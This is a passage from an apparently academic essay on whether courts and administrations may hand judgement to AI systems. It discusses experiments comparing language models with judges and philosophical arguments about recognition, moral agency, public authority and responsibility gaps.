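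Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, as had been the case with the students. The portrayal of the defendant influenced the professional judges, and precedent had much less effect on them. Posner and Saran tried to get GPT-4o to act more like the judges, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, or by telling it to take sympathy into account. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that another language model wrote for them and they edited, GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

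Thirty-one judges deciding one invented appeal provide little evidence about judges in general, but later experiments had similar results. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner reported another experiment on choice of law, the question of which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes about the facts or the law, while the models applied the rules without error. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models varied much less than the people and were far more rigid. Asking the models to predict a judge's decision, or to consider sympathy, made them only somewhat less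 rigid.

Katz and Zamir also found that the rigidity ran in both directions. Models instructed to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models instructed to decide by justice disregarded the law. The human participants balanced the two. A court that used such a model would therefore settle the balance for every defendant at once, in the sentence of instructions it gave the model. (The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer ones may behave differently.)

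Posner attributes the difference to models learning the "official story" of the law. Judges write opinions about rules and precedents, and they don't usually mention that they felt sorry for someone. A model that learns from the opinions may reproduce how judges justify their decisions but not how they make them. Anyone who wants a machine to reinforce human judgement therefore has to say which of the two they mean. The company president's phrase "the decisions made by honest men" could refer to either.

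There is a good case for choosing precedent, since two defendants with the same legal claim should get the same answer, and a judge might be embarrassed to learn that a flattering description had swayed her. Posner replies by asking whether anyone would want law students to be judges. This is weaker than it sounds, because students are unqualified for many reasons, and following precedent may not be one of them. He argues more convincingly that judging has never been purely mechanical. A rule can produce a result that its makers would have hated, and sympathy often makes a judge notice when it does.

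The experiments can't settle this, because they measured what judges decided and not what the judges would defend afterwards. It would help to show the judges both versions of the defendant and ask whether the difference should have mattered. If most said no, the machine that followed precedent would be closer to their considered judgement than their own decisions were, whereas if most said yes, it would have failed to learn something they value. Without that evidence, a court that installs either kind of machine is making a choice about justice that existing law doesn't settle.

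Posner says that language models write polished opinions that are hard to tell from a judge's. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a legal article about using these models to interpret law, argues that their fluency hides fundamental gaps between what the models can do and what legitimate interpretation requires.

### Whose judgement, and from which year

People who label examples often disagree, and the developer has to combine their answers into one. Suppose a social network asks 100 people whether a joke about a religious minority is abusive, and removes anything that at least half of them object to. Eighty of the labellers are outsiders, of whom 30 per cent object. The other 20 belong to the minority, and 90 per cent of them object. That makes 42 objections (24 plus 18), so the joke stays up. With 50 labellers from each group, there would be 60 objections (15 plus 45), and the company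 would remove it. The result depends on whom the company recruited, since each group objects at the same rate in both cases.

Courts also face disagreement, and they handle it with procedures. If only 8 of 12 jurors think a defendant guilty, a jury that must be unanimous will not convict him, but a model trained to match the majority would. The social network's threshold of one half is also a procedure. It may be sensible for jokes, but the company chose it, and so decided how to treat people who disagree. Balagopalan and colleagues expect verdicts to vary across groups, cultures, places and times, and want public oversight to consider whether the right groups take part, though their own labellers all came from a single website.

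Opinions also change after a model is trained. Imagine a firm whose dress code requires "smart" clothes. In 2016 its managers sent home anyone who wore trainers. By 2026 the rule still says "smart", but most of the same managers no longer mind trainers. A model trained on their 2016 decisions would still send people home for wearing them.

People can change their moral opinions just from learning what others do. In a study by Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), people rated a behaviour as more moral after hearing that it was common and less moral after hearing that it was uncommon. Their ratings changed more for questions of fairness and convention than for harm. If opinion outside the laboratory changes in the same way, a model trained on judgements about manners will go out of date sooner than one trained on judgements about violence.

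The finding also raises the possibility that a machine could hold back the change. If the firm's model sends home everyone in trainers, trainers become rare at work, and their rarity may persuade people that wearing them is improper. Deutchman and colleagues did not study machines, so this is only a guess. But the possibility makes later agreement between the model and the managers weak evidence that the model was right all along.

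### The defender's reply

Most of these faults have remedies. A defender can say that developers should train the model on the right question, audit it against fresh human verdicts, and retrain it when opinion changes. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend much of this, asking developers to disclose the question they put to labellers and to test a model on verdicts about the kind of case it will decide. The first remedy helped in their experiments, where models trained on verdicts predicted verdicts better. It was not very expensive either. They paid labellers just under $24,000 for the whole study, but experienced judges reading full case files would cost far more than online workers labelling pictures of dogs.

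Each remedy has a limit. People were more lenient when they had to say whether an item broke a rule, but they might be more or less lenient with the dog's owner standing in front of them, and no survey can fully reproduce that situation. Auditing and retraining both need new human decisions, which people stop making if the machine takes over all the cases. The firm with the dress code would have to keep asking managers to judge some of its employees without seeing the model's answer. Otherwise it would end up retraining the model on the model's own decisions and would keep applying the standards of 2016.

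With those precautions, a defender of learned judgement can still say that the machine "only applies" accepted standards, if she means that it gives the verdicts people would give. She has to specify which people, when they gave their verdicts, and on what sort of cases. She can't say that it follows the same rule they do, since a model can match people's verdicts by a method they would reject, like the essay marker that rewards long words. She also can't call it a mere instrument if its verdict takes effect without anyone else deciding. People may endorse its verdicts on reflection, and the imitation of the New York judges gives that claim some support, but confirming it would require asking them.

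## Whether a person is wronged by not being judged by a person

Suppose two towns have the same criminal law, and their courts give the same sentences for the same offences. In one town, Judge Hale reads every file, listens to the offender and passes sentence. In the other, a machine passes sentence and no person looks at the case. Mark commits a burglary in Hale's town, Daniel commits a matching one in the machine's town, and each gets two years. They receive the same written reasons and can appeal in the same way. Daniel still feels that his court owed him something it didn't give him.

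Daniel can't say that his sentence was too long, because a careful judge gave Mark the same one. Any complaint he has must therefore be about the delegation, not the standard, and it must be one of principle, since better verdicts would not resolve it. Such a complaint meets two of the six conditions for an objection to delegation. To meet the other four, Daniel has to explain why a clerk bound by rules would not have wronged him in the same way, who wronged him and how, why his complaint should count against the interests of people the machine helps, and which decisions the complaint covers.

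Writers on autonomous weapons have the same difficulty. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins observe in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that many people find the idea of machines killing human beings grotesque. But critics have struggled to say why it should matter much to a soldier whether a machine or another soldier kills him.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins had already attempted an answer in 2015, in a paper with Bradley Strawser. They wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better engineering could not remove and that would not also condemn driverless cars. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out their first argument in three steps:

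1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of principles.
2. People cannot do this.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second step draws on philosophers such as John McDowell, who thought that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, would seem wrong in some cases. The first step is weaker. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that a machine can learn from sample cases instead of applying a code, as Chiao's sentencing algorithm would. In any case, the argument gives Daniel little to complain about, because whatever judgement his machine lacked made no difference to his sentence.

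Their other argument would apply even to a machine that always got the answer right. Adapted from war to punishment, it runs:

1. Whoever imposes a serious harm on a person ought to do so for the reasons that justify it.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons, because it cannot take anything to count for or against what it does.
3. So there is something wrong with letting a machine impose a serious harm, even a justified one.

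In support, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser discuss two soldiers who attack only legitimate targets. One is a racist who does it out of hatred, and the other is a sociopath who is unmoved by moral considerations. Most people would still be uneasy about sending either to fight. The racist's equivalent in a court would be a judge who gives every burglar the correct sentence because she enjoys locking people up. Mark could fairly complain about her, even though his sentence was right.

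But Daniel can't make that complaint, since his machine took no pleasure in anything. The sociopath is a closer comparison because he lacks moral reasons rather than having vicious ones. Some of the unease about him is probably fear of what he will do next, which would fade if everyone knew he would never attack the wrong person. Only unease that remained after that would support Daniel.

This objection may not decide much. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a soldier with sound moral judgement who selects the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a weapon with no moral judgement that does so 5 per cent of the time. In a hundred attacks, the weapon would make 15 fewer mistakes. It would be hard to justify the soldier's extra mistakes to their victims by saying that the soldier had better reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that a large enough gain could outweigh their objection,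 though they think it would still have some force. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, replies that human soldiers do not necessarily act ideally either, and argues that some autonomous weapons would be morally preferable.

Human judges don't always act for the right reasons either. A clerk who reads prisoners' sentences off a table while thinking about her holiday is not acting for the reasons that justify them, so the argument seems to count against her too. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser give a partial answer when they discuss sociopaths in the army. They say that an army will inevitably recruit a few, but that a policy of recruiting them would be much worse. Similarly, a town that employs judges will sometimes get an inattentive one, while a town that installs the machine has arranged for every prisoner to be sentenced by something that has no reasons at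 all.

The council that installed the machine may have had excellent reasons, such as wanting burglars to get what they deserve, and nobody expects the timer on a cell door to have reasons of its own. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would say that a timer doesn't choose anything, and that a bullet that chose its own targets would be very different from an ordinary one. Jen Semler, in *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), thinks this confuses what a system can do with what it is. A hurricane is more complex than a gust of wind, but that doesn't make it an agent. If Semler is right, Daniel's machine is more like the timer than it looks, and the important question is whether any person had a reason for giving Daniel two years. The councillors had a reason for the policy, but not for giving Daniel in particular two years, because they had never heard of him.

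### Moral decisions as personal

Robert Sparrow's *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021) gives a different account of what the machine lacks. Sparrow imagines Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car crash. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live for another ten years in worse health. If they stop, his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of ethics experts would give. He does what it suggests and sleeps soundly.

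Sparrow thinks that Adam's behaviour is a caricature of moral reasoning. But there is nothing foolish about a man who uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, or one who leaves a garage to diagnose a fault in his car. In those cases anybody competent could do the thinking. Drawing on the work of Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues that moral decisions are different:

1. A moral decision belongs to the particular person who faces it, and that person cannot escape responsibility for it by following advice.
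2. A decision can belong to someone in this way only if it makes sense to imagine them feeling remorse for it.
3. It makes no sense to imagine a machine feeling remorse, because it has no life that guilt could ruin or forgiveness could change.
4. So a machine cannot make moral decisions.

Unlike the machine, a clerk who stops a sick man's benefits because the rules require it may be ashamed of it for years.

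It is less clear that the argument gives Daniel a complaint. Sparrow concludes that people make all the moral decisions, and that a machine's designers or users are responsible for whatever it does. On his view, the officials who switched the machine on made a moral decision about burglars in Daniel's town. They may have been as shallow as Adam. If they owed the town's future prisoners serious thought, they wronged Daniel by giving them none, but not if they considered the decision carefully.

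A judge's decision also differs from Adam's. Adam has to decide because Zack is his father, and a stranger could hardly take over. If Judge Hale falls ill, a colleague takes over her cases, and Mark would have reason to worry if it mattered which judge he got. Courts try to make sentencing impersonal, much as Sparrow says engineering is. Sparrow could answer that whichever judge passes sentence still has to live with having done so.

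In *Robots and Respect*, an article on autonomous weapons, Sparrow argues that the case for letting these weapons select targets in some restricted settings is stronger than critics have usually admitted. He still defends the intuition that there is something ethically problematic about letting them do this.

### Susienka on bearing the moral weight

The argument that comes closest to stating Daniel's complaint is about what a court owes to the person in front of it. The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), is concerned with grave decisions made within a relationship that already involves duties, like the one between a judge and a defendant or a doctor and a patient. Her argument goes roughly like this:

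1. People are entitled to recognition respect simply because they are human moral agents.
2. When a decision cuts to the core of a person's life, recognition respect requires someone to bear its moral weight.
3. A machine cannot bear that weight.
4. So a person whose case only a machine decides does not get the respect they are owed, even if the decision is correct.

A person bears the weight of a decision only if they endorse it as right for this individual, knowing what it will do to his life. Reading out a machine's result is not enough, because someone can do that without making the judgement their own. Susienka also thinks that people should feel something when they make a life-changing decision about someone else. Suppose Judge Hale knows that Mark will miss two years of his daughter's childhood, and after thinking about it she still believes the sentence is right. She has borne the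 weight of the decision about Mark, but no one in Daniel's town has done this for Daniel.

Susienka argues that a machine can treat everybody alike without recognising any of them. To recognise Daniel, somebody has to see him as a human being of equal worth who is vulnerable to the decision, and she thinks a machine can't do that because it has no self-consciousness and shares none of our vulnerability. This is her reply to a defender of the machine who might say that identical treatment shows everybody equal respect.

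Real judges often fall short of this too. Hale might have forty cases on a Friday and by four o'clock no longer be thinking about anyone's daughter. Susienka can consistently say that Hale then fails Mark as well. The two cases still differ, because Hale had a duty to Mark and he can reproach her for neglecting it, whereas no one in the other town ever took on that duty towards Daniel. But this difference is smaller than the one between a thoughtful judge and a machine. If most judges are like Hale on a Friday afternoon, Mark's court reliably gives him only a chance of recognition.

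The clerk who has to follow rules is a harder case. If the law fixes the sentence for burglary at two years and Hale thinks that too long, she can't honestly endorse it. She can still look at Mark, tell him she has to impose it, and feel bad about it. That gives him part of what Susienka thinks he is owed, so the objection also applies to rule-bound officials, but less than to machines.

### Speed cameras, absent victims and the limits of dignity

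Hardly anyone feels that a speed camera has denied them recognition. In the 1960s the British computer scientist Donald Michie observed that drivers would prefer a traffic light to a policeman directing traffic. According to *A moral companion*, he argued that people could trust the light to be fair. Susienka's view is compatible with this, because a £100 fine doesn't usually affect what matters most in anyone's life. But the same camera can catch a delivery driver who is one offence away from losing his licence and his job. If the stakes determine when someone is entitled to a human decision, he may be entitled to one when another driver caught by the same camera isn't.

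Susienka leaves the exact limits to public debate, but she expects decisions about liberty, health and relationships to fall within them. Her argument could therefore apply even to automatic deportation under a perfectly clear standard.

Those who adopt the machine might also claim to be showing respect. Suppose the councillors in Daniel's town spent a year on the question, visited the prison, and chose the machine after finding that their judges gave poor burglars longer sentences than rich ones. They clearly took defendants seriously, but they knew nothing about Daniel, and Susienka thinks he is owed attention as an individual. An official could give him some in perhaps an hour by reading his file, meeting him and telling him honestly that she agreed with the machine. Susienka doubts that this would be enough, partly because officials under pressure to go along with a machine rarely disagree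 with it.

The people whose houses Mark and Daniel burgled may care much more about whether the court convicts the right man than about whether a person or a machine does it, and so may an innocent defendant. Suppose the two courts are no longer equally accurate, and out of every thousand innocent defendants, Hale's court convicts 20 and the machine convicts 2. An innocent man who chose Hale for the sake of recognition would be ten times as likely to go to prison. Very few people would make that choice for themselves, and it would be worse to make it for someone else.

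Susienka accepts much of this. She says that a machine might sometimes be the best option overall, and that people should then be honest about what they are giving up. She also doesn't rule out letting people choose a machine judge, for instance because courts in their country have a history of bias against people like them. Her argument therefore supports a complaint strong enough to require a town to pay for human judges who are as accurate as the machine, but probably not strong enough to require it to accept many more wrongful convictions.

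The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh would deny that the town gives up anything important. He argues that people have to accept human officials' biases, whereas they could build robots to be "unbiased engines of legal purpose". He considers this the perfection of the rule of law. In his work on weapons, MacIntosh also responds to the objection that using robots violates human dignity. If he is right about the rule of law, an unbiased machine gives Daniel something that most defendants in history have lacked. But fairness differs from recognition, since a father could divide his estate equally among his children without ever having taken an interest in any of them.

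Amanda Sharkey, who writes about the ethics of robots, criticised dignity arguments more cautiously in 2019. She accepted that autonomous weapons offend against human dignity in several ways, but said that other weapons and technologies do too. For this reason, and because the concept is ambiguous, she advised opponents of these weapons not to rely on dignity alone. Her point applies to courts, since a ten-minute hearing over a bad video link, or three men in a cell built for one, is also an affront to a prisoner's dignity. Anyone who objects to the machine on grounds of dignity has to explain what is special about its affront. Susienka does explain this, so her argument is better than a bare appeal to dignity, but it doesn't show that Daniel's treatment is worse than being held in the overcrowded cell.

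### What people lose by handing judgement over

Susienka thinks that delegation also harms the people who delegate. She borrows the idea of effective responsibility from the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracies start to fail when people feel shut out and believe their input makes no difference. Judging particular cases is one way people keep asking whether their laws are right. She quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who wrote that in a free society every statement of what the law requires is also a question about whether to follow it. If Daniel's town uses the machine for twenty years, nobody there will have had to look at a burglar in that time and decide he should go to prison. People may gradually stop asking whether prison is the right punishment for burglary.

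Semler describes an extreme version, which she calls "Moral Shrinking", in which people hand all their moral decisions to accurate machines until they have almost nothing left to do except set the machines up. She thinks this world would be worse than ours even if people took full responsibility for everything the machines did, because acting morally towards others is valuable in itself. People would also get worse at making moral decisions through lack of practice.

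These losses build up over time, and a single sentence by machine would add very little to them. They are also losses to the townspeople, so they don't explain what is wrong with Daniel's own treatment. Mark might even resent the argument if he thought his trial was partly a way to keep Judge Hale's moral abilities in practice. Patients let trainee surgeons practise on them, but expect a supervisor to make sure the operation goes as well as it otherwise would. If Hale's sentences are as good as the machine's, Mark has nothing to resent, and the benefit to the town is a good reason to keep her.

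### The complaint about being judged by statistics

Susienka adds a complaint that many people would probably make first: "I deserve a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". A machine that learns from data draws on facts about thousands of other people, and she says we can learn nothing about any individual case from probability.

Statistics about other people can still be evidence about an individual. If 70 out of 100 people with a certain medical condition have a stroke within a year, a patient with that condition would be unwise to ignore the figure just because it was about other people. Human courts use statistics too. An expert who testifies that the blood on a broken window matches the defendant's DNA will usually say how rarely such a match would occur by chance. Judge Hale also generalises from experience. If she expects a burglar with a drug habit to offend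 again, it's because she has seen many others do so.

A better version of the complaint is that a forecast based on Daniel's postcode, unlike the DNA evidence, concerns what his neighbours did, and he can't do much about them. If he got an extra six months because of his address, he would have every right to be angry. But he would be just as angry if Hale had added the six months, so his objection would be to punishing people for where they live.

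Comparing people is also part of ordinary justice. A court can't treat like cases alike without deciding that Daniel is like certain other burglars in the ways that matter. But he may differ from them in some way that nobody recorded, such as having broken in to fetch medicine for his brother. This is a serious worry about any machine that uses only the recorded facts. It wouldn't apply to a machine that could take such things into account. And since Daniel's sentence is the same in both courts, no unrecorded difference affected it.

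### Judges who could be judged

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson proposed in 2019 that the people who make certain decisions should be liable to have the same decisions made about them. They call this role-reversible judgement. As Semler summarises it, their point concerns democratic legitimacy, and it holds even if someone outside the rule would have made exactly the same decision. Applied to the courts, the argument is:

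1. Some decisions affirm values that the members of a community share, and these values bind the people who decide as well as the people they decide about.
2. Such a decision is democratically legitimate only if whoever makes it is also subject to the rule.
3. The machine is not subject to the criminal law, because it can't commit burglary and nobody can send it to prison.
4. So its sentences lack democratic legitimacy, even when they are correct.

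Judge Hale could be arrested tomorrow and end up in Mark's position. This is true whatever her mood, so tired and indifferent officials don't undermine the argument. The argument also covers clerks, because the woman who stops people's benefits may one day need benefits herself. Of the arguments considered here, this one most clearly distinguishes a machine from a rule-bound official.

It is hard to say how reversible the roles have to be. Hale is rich and respectable, and she will almost certainly never burgle a house. A sixty-year-old judge who sentences a fifteen-year-old boy under juvenile law can never again be in his position. An immigration officer who is a citizen can't be deported for overstaying a visa. If the decider had to face a real prospect of the same treatment, a great many human decisions would fail the test.

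Perhaps the deciders need only live under the same law. The councillors in Daniel's town do, and the machine would sentence them exactly as it sentenced him. Its defenders can say that this is the kind of reversibility that protects people, because councillors who might end up before the machine have a reason to make sure it is fair. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could correctly answer that no one who shares Daniel's position decided his case, but it is hard to see what he personally lost, since he got the same sentence as Mark. The argument works better as a claim on behalf of the whole town, whose members may want to judge one another and not merely live under the same judge. How many wrongful convictions they should accept in exchange is a separate question.

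### Whether a machine that was a moral agent would be different

All of these arguments depend on something the machine lacks, so they might not apply to a different kind of machine. Semler, who considers this possibility in detail, argues that existing systems are not moral agents, and that people who hand moral decisions to them replace actions with mere behaviour.

Semler gives the example of Camilla, an executive who has to fire one of two employees and has no time to choose between them. Company policy lets her delegate the choice to her assistant manager or to an AI system, and both would choose correctly and give good reasons. Semler thinks it would still be wrong to use the AI system. Suppose one of the employees, Fabiana, is fired and believes it was a mistake. If the assistant manager chose to fire her, she can at least accuse him of wronging her and demand an apology. If the system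 chose to fire her, it can't have wronged her, any more than the wind wrongs a man it blows over. She could complain that Camilla delegated the decision, but her grievance is about the firing itself. Semler adds that a right to a fair decision becomes trivial if whatever makes the decision can't violate that right.

This would explain Daniel's sense that something is missing even though his sentence is correct. But Fabiana's right is surely a right against her employer. If a badly maintained crane at work dropped a crate on her foot, she could hold the company to account for both the broken foot and the poor maintenance. The crane's inability to wrong her wouldn't trivialise her right to a safe workplace. Similarly, if the machine had given Daniel four years, he could have complained to the state about the two extra years. Semler also allows a person to waive the opportunity to be wronged,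 provided that the person, not the delegator, makes the choice.

She then imagines a future machine that understands moral reasons and acts on them, but has no conscious experience. She thinks this is possible in principle, though not in the near future. If such a machine sentenced Daniel, it would do so because he deserved it, and it could wrong him by getting it wrong. That would answer the argument from acting for the right reasons, as well as Semler's own argument about Fabiana. (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would deny that anyone could build it.)

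Other complaints would remain. The machine would know that prison is bad for Daniel without feeling anything about it, so it still could not bear the weight of sending him there, on Susienka's account, or feel remorse in Sparrow's sense. Some philosophers reply that even a company can have everything that matters in guilt, because it can accept responsibility, make amends and change its behaviour. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* similarly argues that useful military robots would have to interpret people's expressions of blame and respond to them. Semler thinks this leaves something out, because after an oil spill people may get compensation and a safety review from the company and still want someone to feel bad about it.

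For these reasons she would let the unfeeling moral agent do some jobs but not others. It could run a garage, where a mechanic may have to decide whether a customer with a sick cat should jump the queue. It could do one-off medical screenings, though some patients might reasonably prefer a human doctor for a long illness. It should not sit on a jury, because jurors should be the defendant's peers. It would have no welfare of its own and could not be in the defendant's position, so Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's objection would still apply to it. Daniel's judge has the same power over his liberty as a juror would.

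A machine that could suffer, fear prison and worry about its mistakes would meet nearly all of these objections. Sparrow suspects it would be unclear whether such a thing was a machine. Susienka would still ask whether people should hand their responsibility for one another to something outside the relationships that created that responsibility. Similarly, a wise and compassionate foreign judge would have no right to sentence Daniel unless someone with the authority to appoint her had done so.

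## Whose decision it is: public authority and responsibility

Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel, two Israeli legal scholars, have an argument that would rule out a town appointing a machine to sentence Daniel, even if the town may appoint a foreign judge. The argument concerns who can act in the name of the public, and they first used it against private prisons and mercenaries. If they are right, a machine could give Daniel exactly the sentence the law requires, and it still wouldn't be the town's sentence.

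### Acting in the public's name

Punishment is their main example. They think that a state punishes a burglar to condemn what he did, and that condemnation depends on who expresses it. If a stranger locks the burglar in a cellar for two years, he loses as much of his life as he would in prison, but his fellow citizens haven't condemned him. Dorfman and Harel make a similar argument about private prisons in *The Case Against Privatization*. Even if the company's guards do exactly what the state ordered, their actions don't count as the state carrying out its own order.

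The reason is how the guards follow the order. Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, explains the underlying distinction, although he rejects the argument. An agent with "fidelity by reason" carries out a task as he thinks best. He may do it very well, but his acts remain his own. An agent with "fidelity by deference" acts from the public's point of view. Suppose a prison governor believes that solitary confinement improves people, while the public thinks it cruel. If he defers to the public, he won't use it, even where the rules leave the choice to him. Max Weber described something similar when he wrote that officials take pride in conscientiously carrying out policies they disagree with.

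The public rarely has a ready-made view about what should happen in a particular cell on a particular night. Dorfman and Harel therefore say that officials must work out together, in a "community of practice", what the public interest requires. Politicians must also be able to intervene to change how the officials work. Citizens have some influence over the politicians, and through them over the officials. Citizens should therefore take some responsibility for what the officials do, though they aren't to blame for all of it.

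Put together, the argument runs:

1. Some acts, such as punishment, achieve their purpose only if the public performs them.
2. An agent's act counts as the public's only if the agent defers to the public's point of view.
3. To defer in this way, the agent must belong to a practice in which officials work out the public interest together and politicians can intervene.
4. A private contractor does not belong to such a practice.
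5. So a private contractor cannot punish anyone in the public's name.

A machine also seems to fail at the third step, since it can't argue with colleagues about what the public interest requires. Harel and Gadi Perl extended the argument to algorithms in a paper summarised in *Introduction to the Special Issue* (Duus-Otterstrom and Herlin-Karnell, 2024). They accept that algorithms might make better decisions than judges or other officials. But they think the algorithm, rather than the public, is then the agent behind the decision, and that it can't adequately explain its reasons.

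In *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, Dorfman and Harel (2024) say that for a decision to be made in the public's name, people must be able to discuss and debate it openly. This requires transparency, "particitability" (roughly, openness to public participation) and challengeability. They say that algorithms often fail to meet these conditions, for structural reasons that won't go away with time.

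The word "often" matters because some programs could do quite well. Officials can publish a speed camera's code, councillors can debate the margin it allows, and a driver can dispute the reading. The objection is much stronger against a model that has learned from thousands of old cases its own way of sorting people. Better methods of explanation might remove the failure if it occurs because nobody can explain such a model. But if it occurs because only people can take part in a community of practice, the objection is one of principle and no engineering will help.

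Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* is a good test of the second version. In it, the United States has replaced elections with a computer called Multivac, which picks one citizen, asks him questions, and works out from his answers and other data how the country would have voted. If Multivac is always right, the winner is the person the public would have chosen, but most of us would say the public hasn't chosen anyone.

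Dorfman and Harel can explain this, because nobody debated the choice or made it. But on Volokh's reading, their theory also gives Multivac a surprisingly good claim to authority. He says they require an authority to adopt the point of view of the people it represents and to have an accurate way of finding out what that is, but don't strictly require democratic procedures. Multivac could be far more accurate than any minister. To exclude it, Dorfman and Harel have to rely on the demand for open debate, which a town could partly meet by debating the machine before installing it.

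### Officials who have already spoken

The obvious reply is that a system's decisions belong to the officials who adopted it. A road sign can't take anyone's point of view into account, but the speed limit is still the decision of the authority that set it. In the same way, a program's sentences are the decisions of the council that debated and adopted it and can withdraw it next week. Politicians can also change a program overnight, while changing the habits of several hundred judges might take ten years.

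Other arrangements that people already accept strengthen the reply. Volokh points out that juries and independent agencies don't fit the theory, because politicians have no place in their decisions. Jurors who have only just met are hardly a community of practice, and no minister may tell them what to decide, but when they convict someone, the conviction is still the state's. If Dorfman and Harel loosen their conditions enough to include juries, a program that officials regularly review may qualify too. Goran Duus-Otterstrom and Andrei Poama make a related point about prisons. According to the summary by Duus-Otterstrom and Herlin-Karnell, they think the arguments against private prisons count equally against public ones.

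Volokh also doubts that anyone ever acts in the public's name. If a friend buys him a present and tries hard to choose what he would have chosen, the friend has still made the choice for him. Adopting the point of view of millions of people who disagree with one another is even harder. If he is right that governments act only for people, not in their name, then replacing officials with a machine takes away nothing that the officials provided.

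The reply has a limit, because a council can only have decided what it considered. Suppose the councillors in Daniel's town wrote a rule that gives a two-year sentence to anyone who burgles an empty house at night. A program that applies this rule carries out their decision. If they instead bought a model trained on past sentencing decisions, they decided only to stand by whatever it produces. They are like someone who signs a blank cheque and has to pay an amount she didn't choose. The town must answer for Daniel's two years, but nobody there has decided that he deserves them.

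Anyone who thinks punishment exists to condemn the offender has reason to care about this point. Volokh notes that many economists of law see punishment only as a way to encourage good behaviour, and they can ignore the point. It also matters less for tax bills and parking fines, which express little condemnation. For such decisions, Dorfman and Harel (2015) have a weaker argument. In *Against Privatization as Such*, they warn that handing over one service after another turns a political system in which people share responsibility into a fragmented one. The worry applies to machines too, but it doesn't give anyone grounds to complain about a particular fine.

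### Where the law requires a person

Legislators have to decide which acts of an automatic system will count as the state's. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automatic administrative decision only if a legal provision permits the automation and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment ("Beurteilungsspielraum") (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). An examiner, for example, has such a margin when deciding whether an answer is satisfactory.

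For example, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* allows the broadcaster to issue broadcasting fee notices without any human involvement, but again only where the decision involves no discretion or margin of assessment.

The conditions in Section 35a fit the idea that officials can speak through a machine. Lawmakers must have authorised the automation and left officials no discretion. But programmers may still have to make several choices when they turn such a rule into code, as the 52 programs for one speed limit showed. Section 35a keeps officials' discretion away from the machine, but it doesn't ensure that a legislator has made every choice in the code.

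Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, says that most German states have copied section 35a, but that federal tax and social security law lets an authority fully automate a decision unless something about the case calls for an official. This is more flexible than section 35a, which excludes whole kinds of power from full automation. But a taxpayer whose circumstances are unusual in a way the form doesn't record may never reach an official.

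Neither approach would have prevented the problem in *Pintarich*, where a tax officer with full authority sent a computer-generated letter without reading it. That process was only partly automatic. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision because no mental process had produced it. They took this test from Justice Finn's reasoning in an earlier immigration case, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains.

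Like Harel and Perl's view, the majority's test requires a person behind the decision, and that requirement can lead to unfair results. Under the test, the tax office could write to a man in its own name, let him borrow the money and pay, and then disown the letter because its officer hadn't been thinking about the interest.

Justice Kerr dissented because he thought automation might soon make that test obsolete. He would have held the office to what its letter said. On his view, an authority can act through its systems whether or not anyone was thinking at the time. That protects people who rely on what an authority tells them. It also makes automatic fines easier to defend, since the driver can't object that nobody decided to fine her.

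A taxpayer might therefore prefer the majority's test when a machine fines him and Kerr's when it lets him off. The two cases can fairly be treated differently because the tax office chose how to produce its letters and the taxpayer didn't, so the office has a much weaker claim to benefit from its own failure to think. A court could hold an authority to a letter that people had relied on and still require a clear law before the authority fined anyone automatically.

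### The responsibility gap

Even when a decision clearly belongs to the state, it can be hard to say who is to blame if it is wrong. Imagine that a benefits office uses a learning model to detect fraud. The model stops payments to a woman called Nadia because it has learned that people who move house often are more likely to be cheating. She had moved three times in a year to get away from a violent husband. The argument for a responsibility gap goes:

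1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had some control over it.
2. The model's makers could not foresee what it would do to Nadia, because it worked out its own criteria from the data.
3. The officials who used it did not control what it did to her, because they neither chose the criteria nor saw her case.
4. Nobody can sensibly blame the model.
5. So nobody is to blame for what happened to Nadia, although it seems that somebody should be.

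The argument is usually credited to Andreas Matthias, who described a responsibility gap in 2004. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, he thought the gap was growing because it becomes less reasonable to hold people responsible as computers become more complex and people can intervene less. Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, and that if a weapon is sufficiently autonomous, it would be unfair to hold the programmers, the commanding officer or the weapon itself responsible. In his later paper on Adam and the ethics app, by contrast, he holds the designers or users responsible for whatever a machine does.

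The premise about foresight is weaker than it looks. The makers could easily have predicted that a fraud-detection model would flag some innocent people, even though they couldn't have predicted what would happen to Nadia. Similarly, we blame the owner of a badly trained dog when it bites a postman, even if she didn't know which one it would bite.

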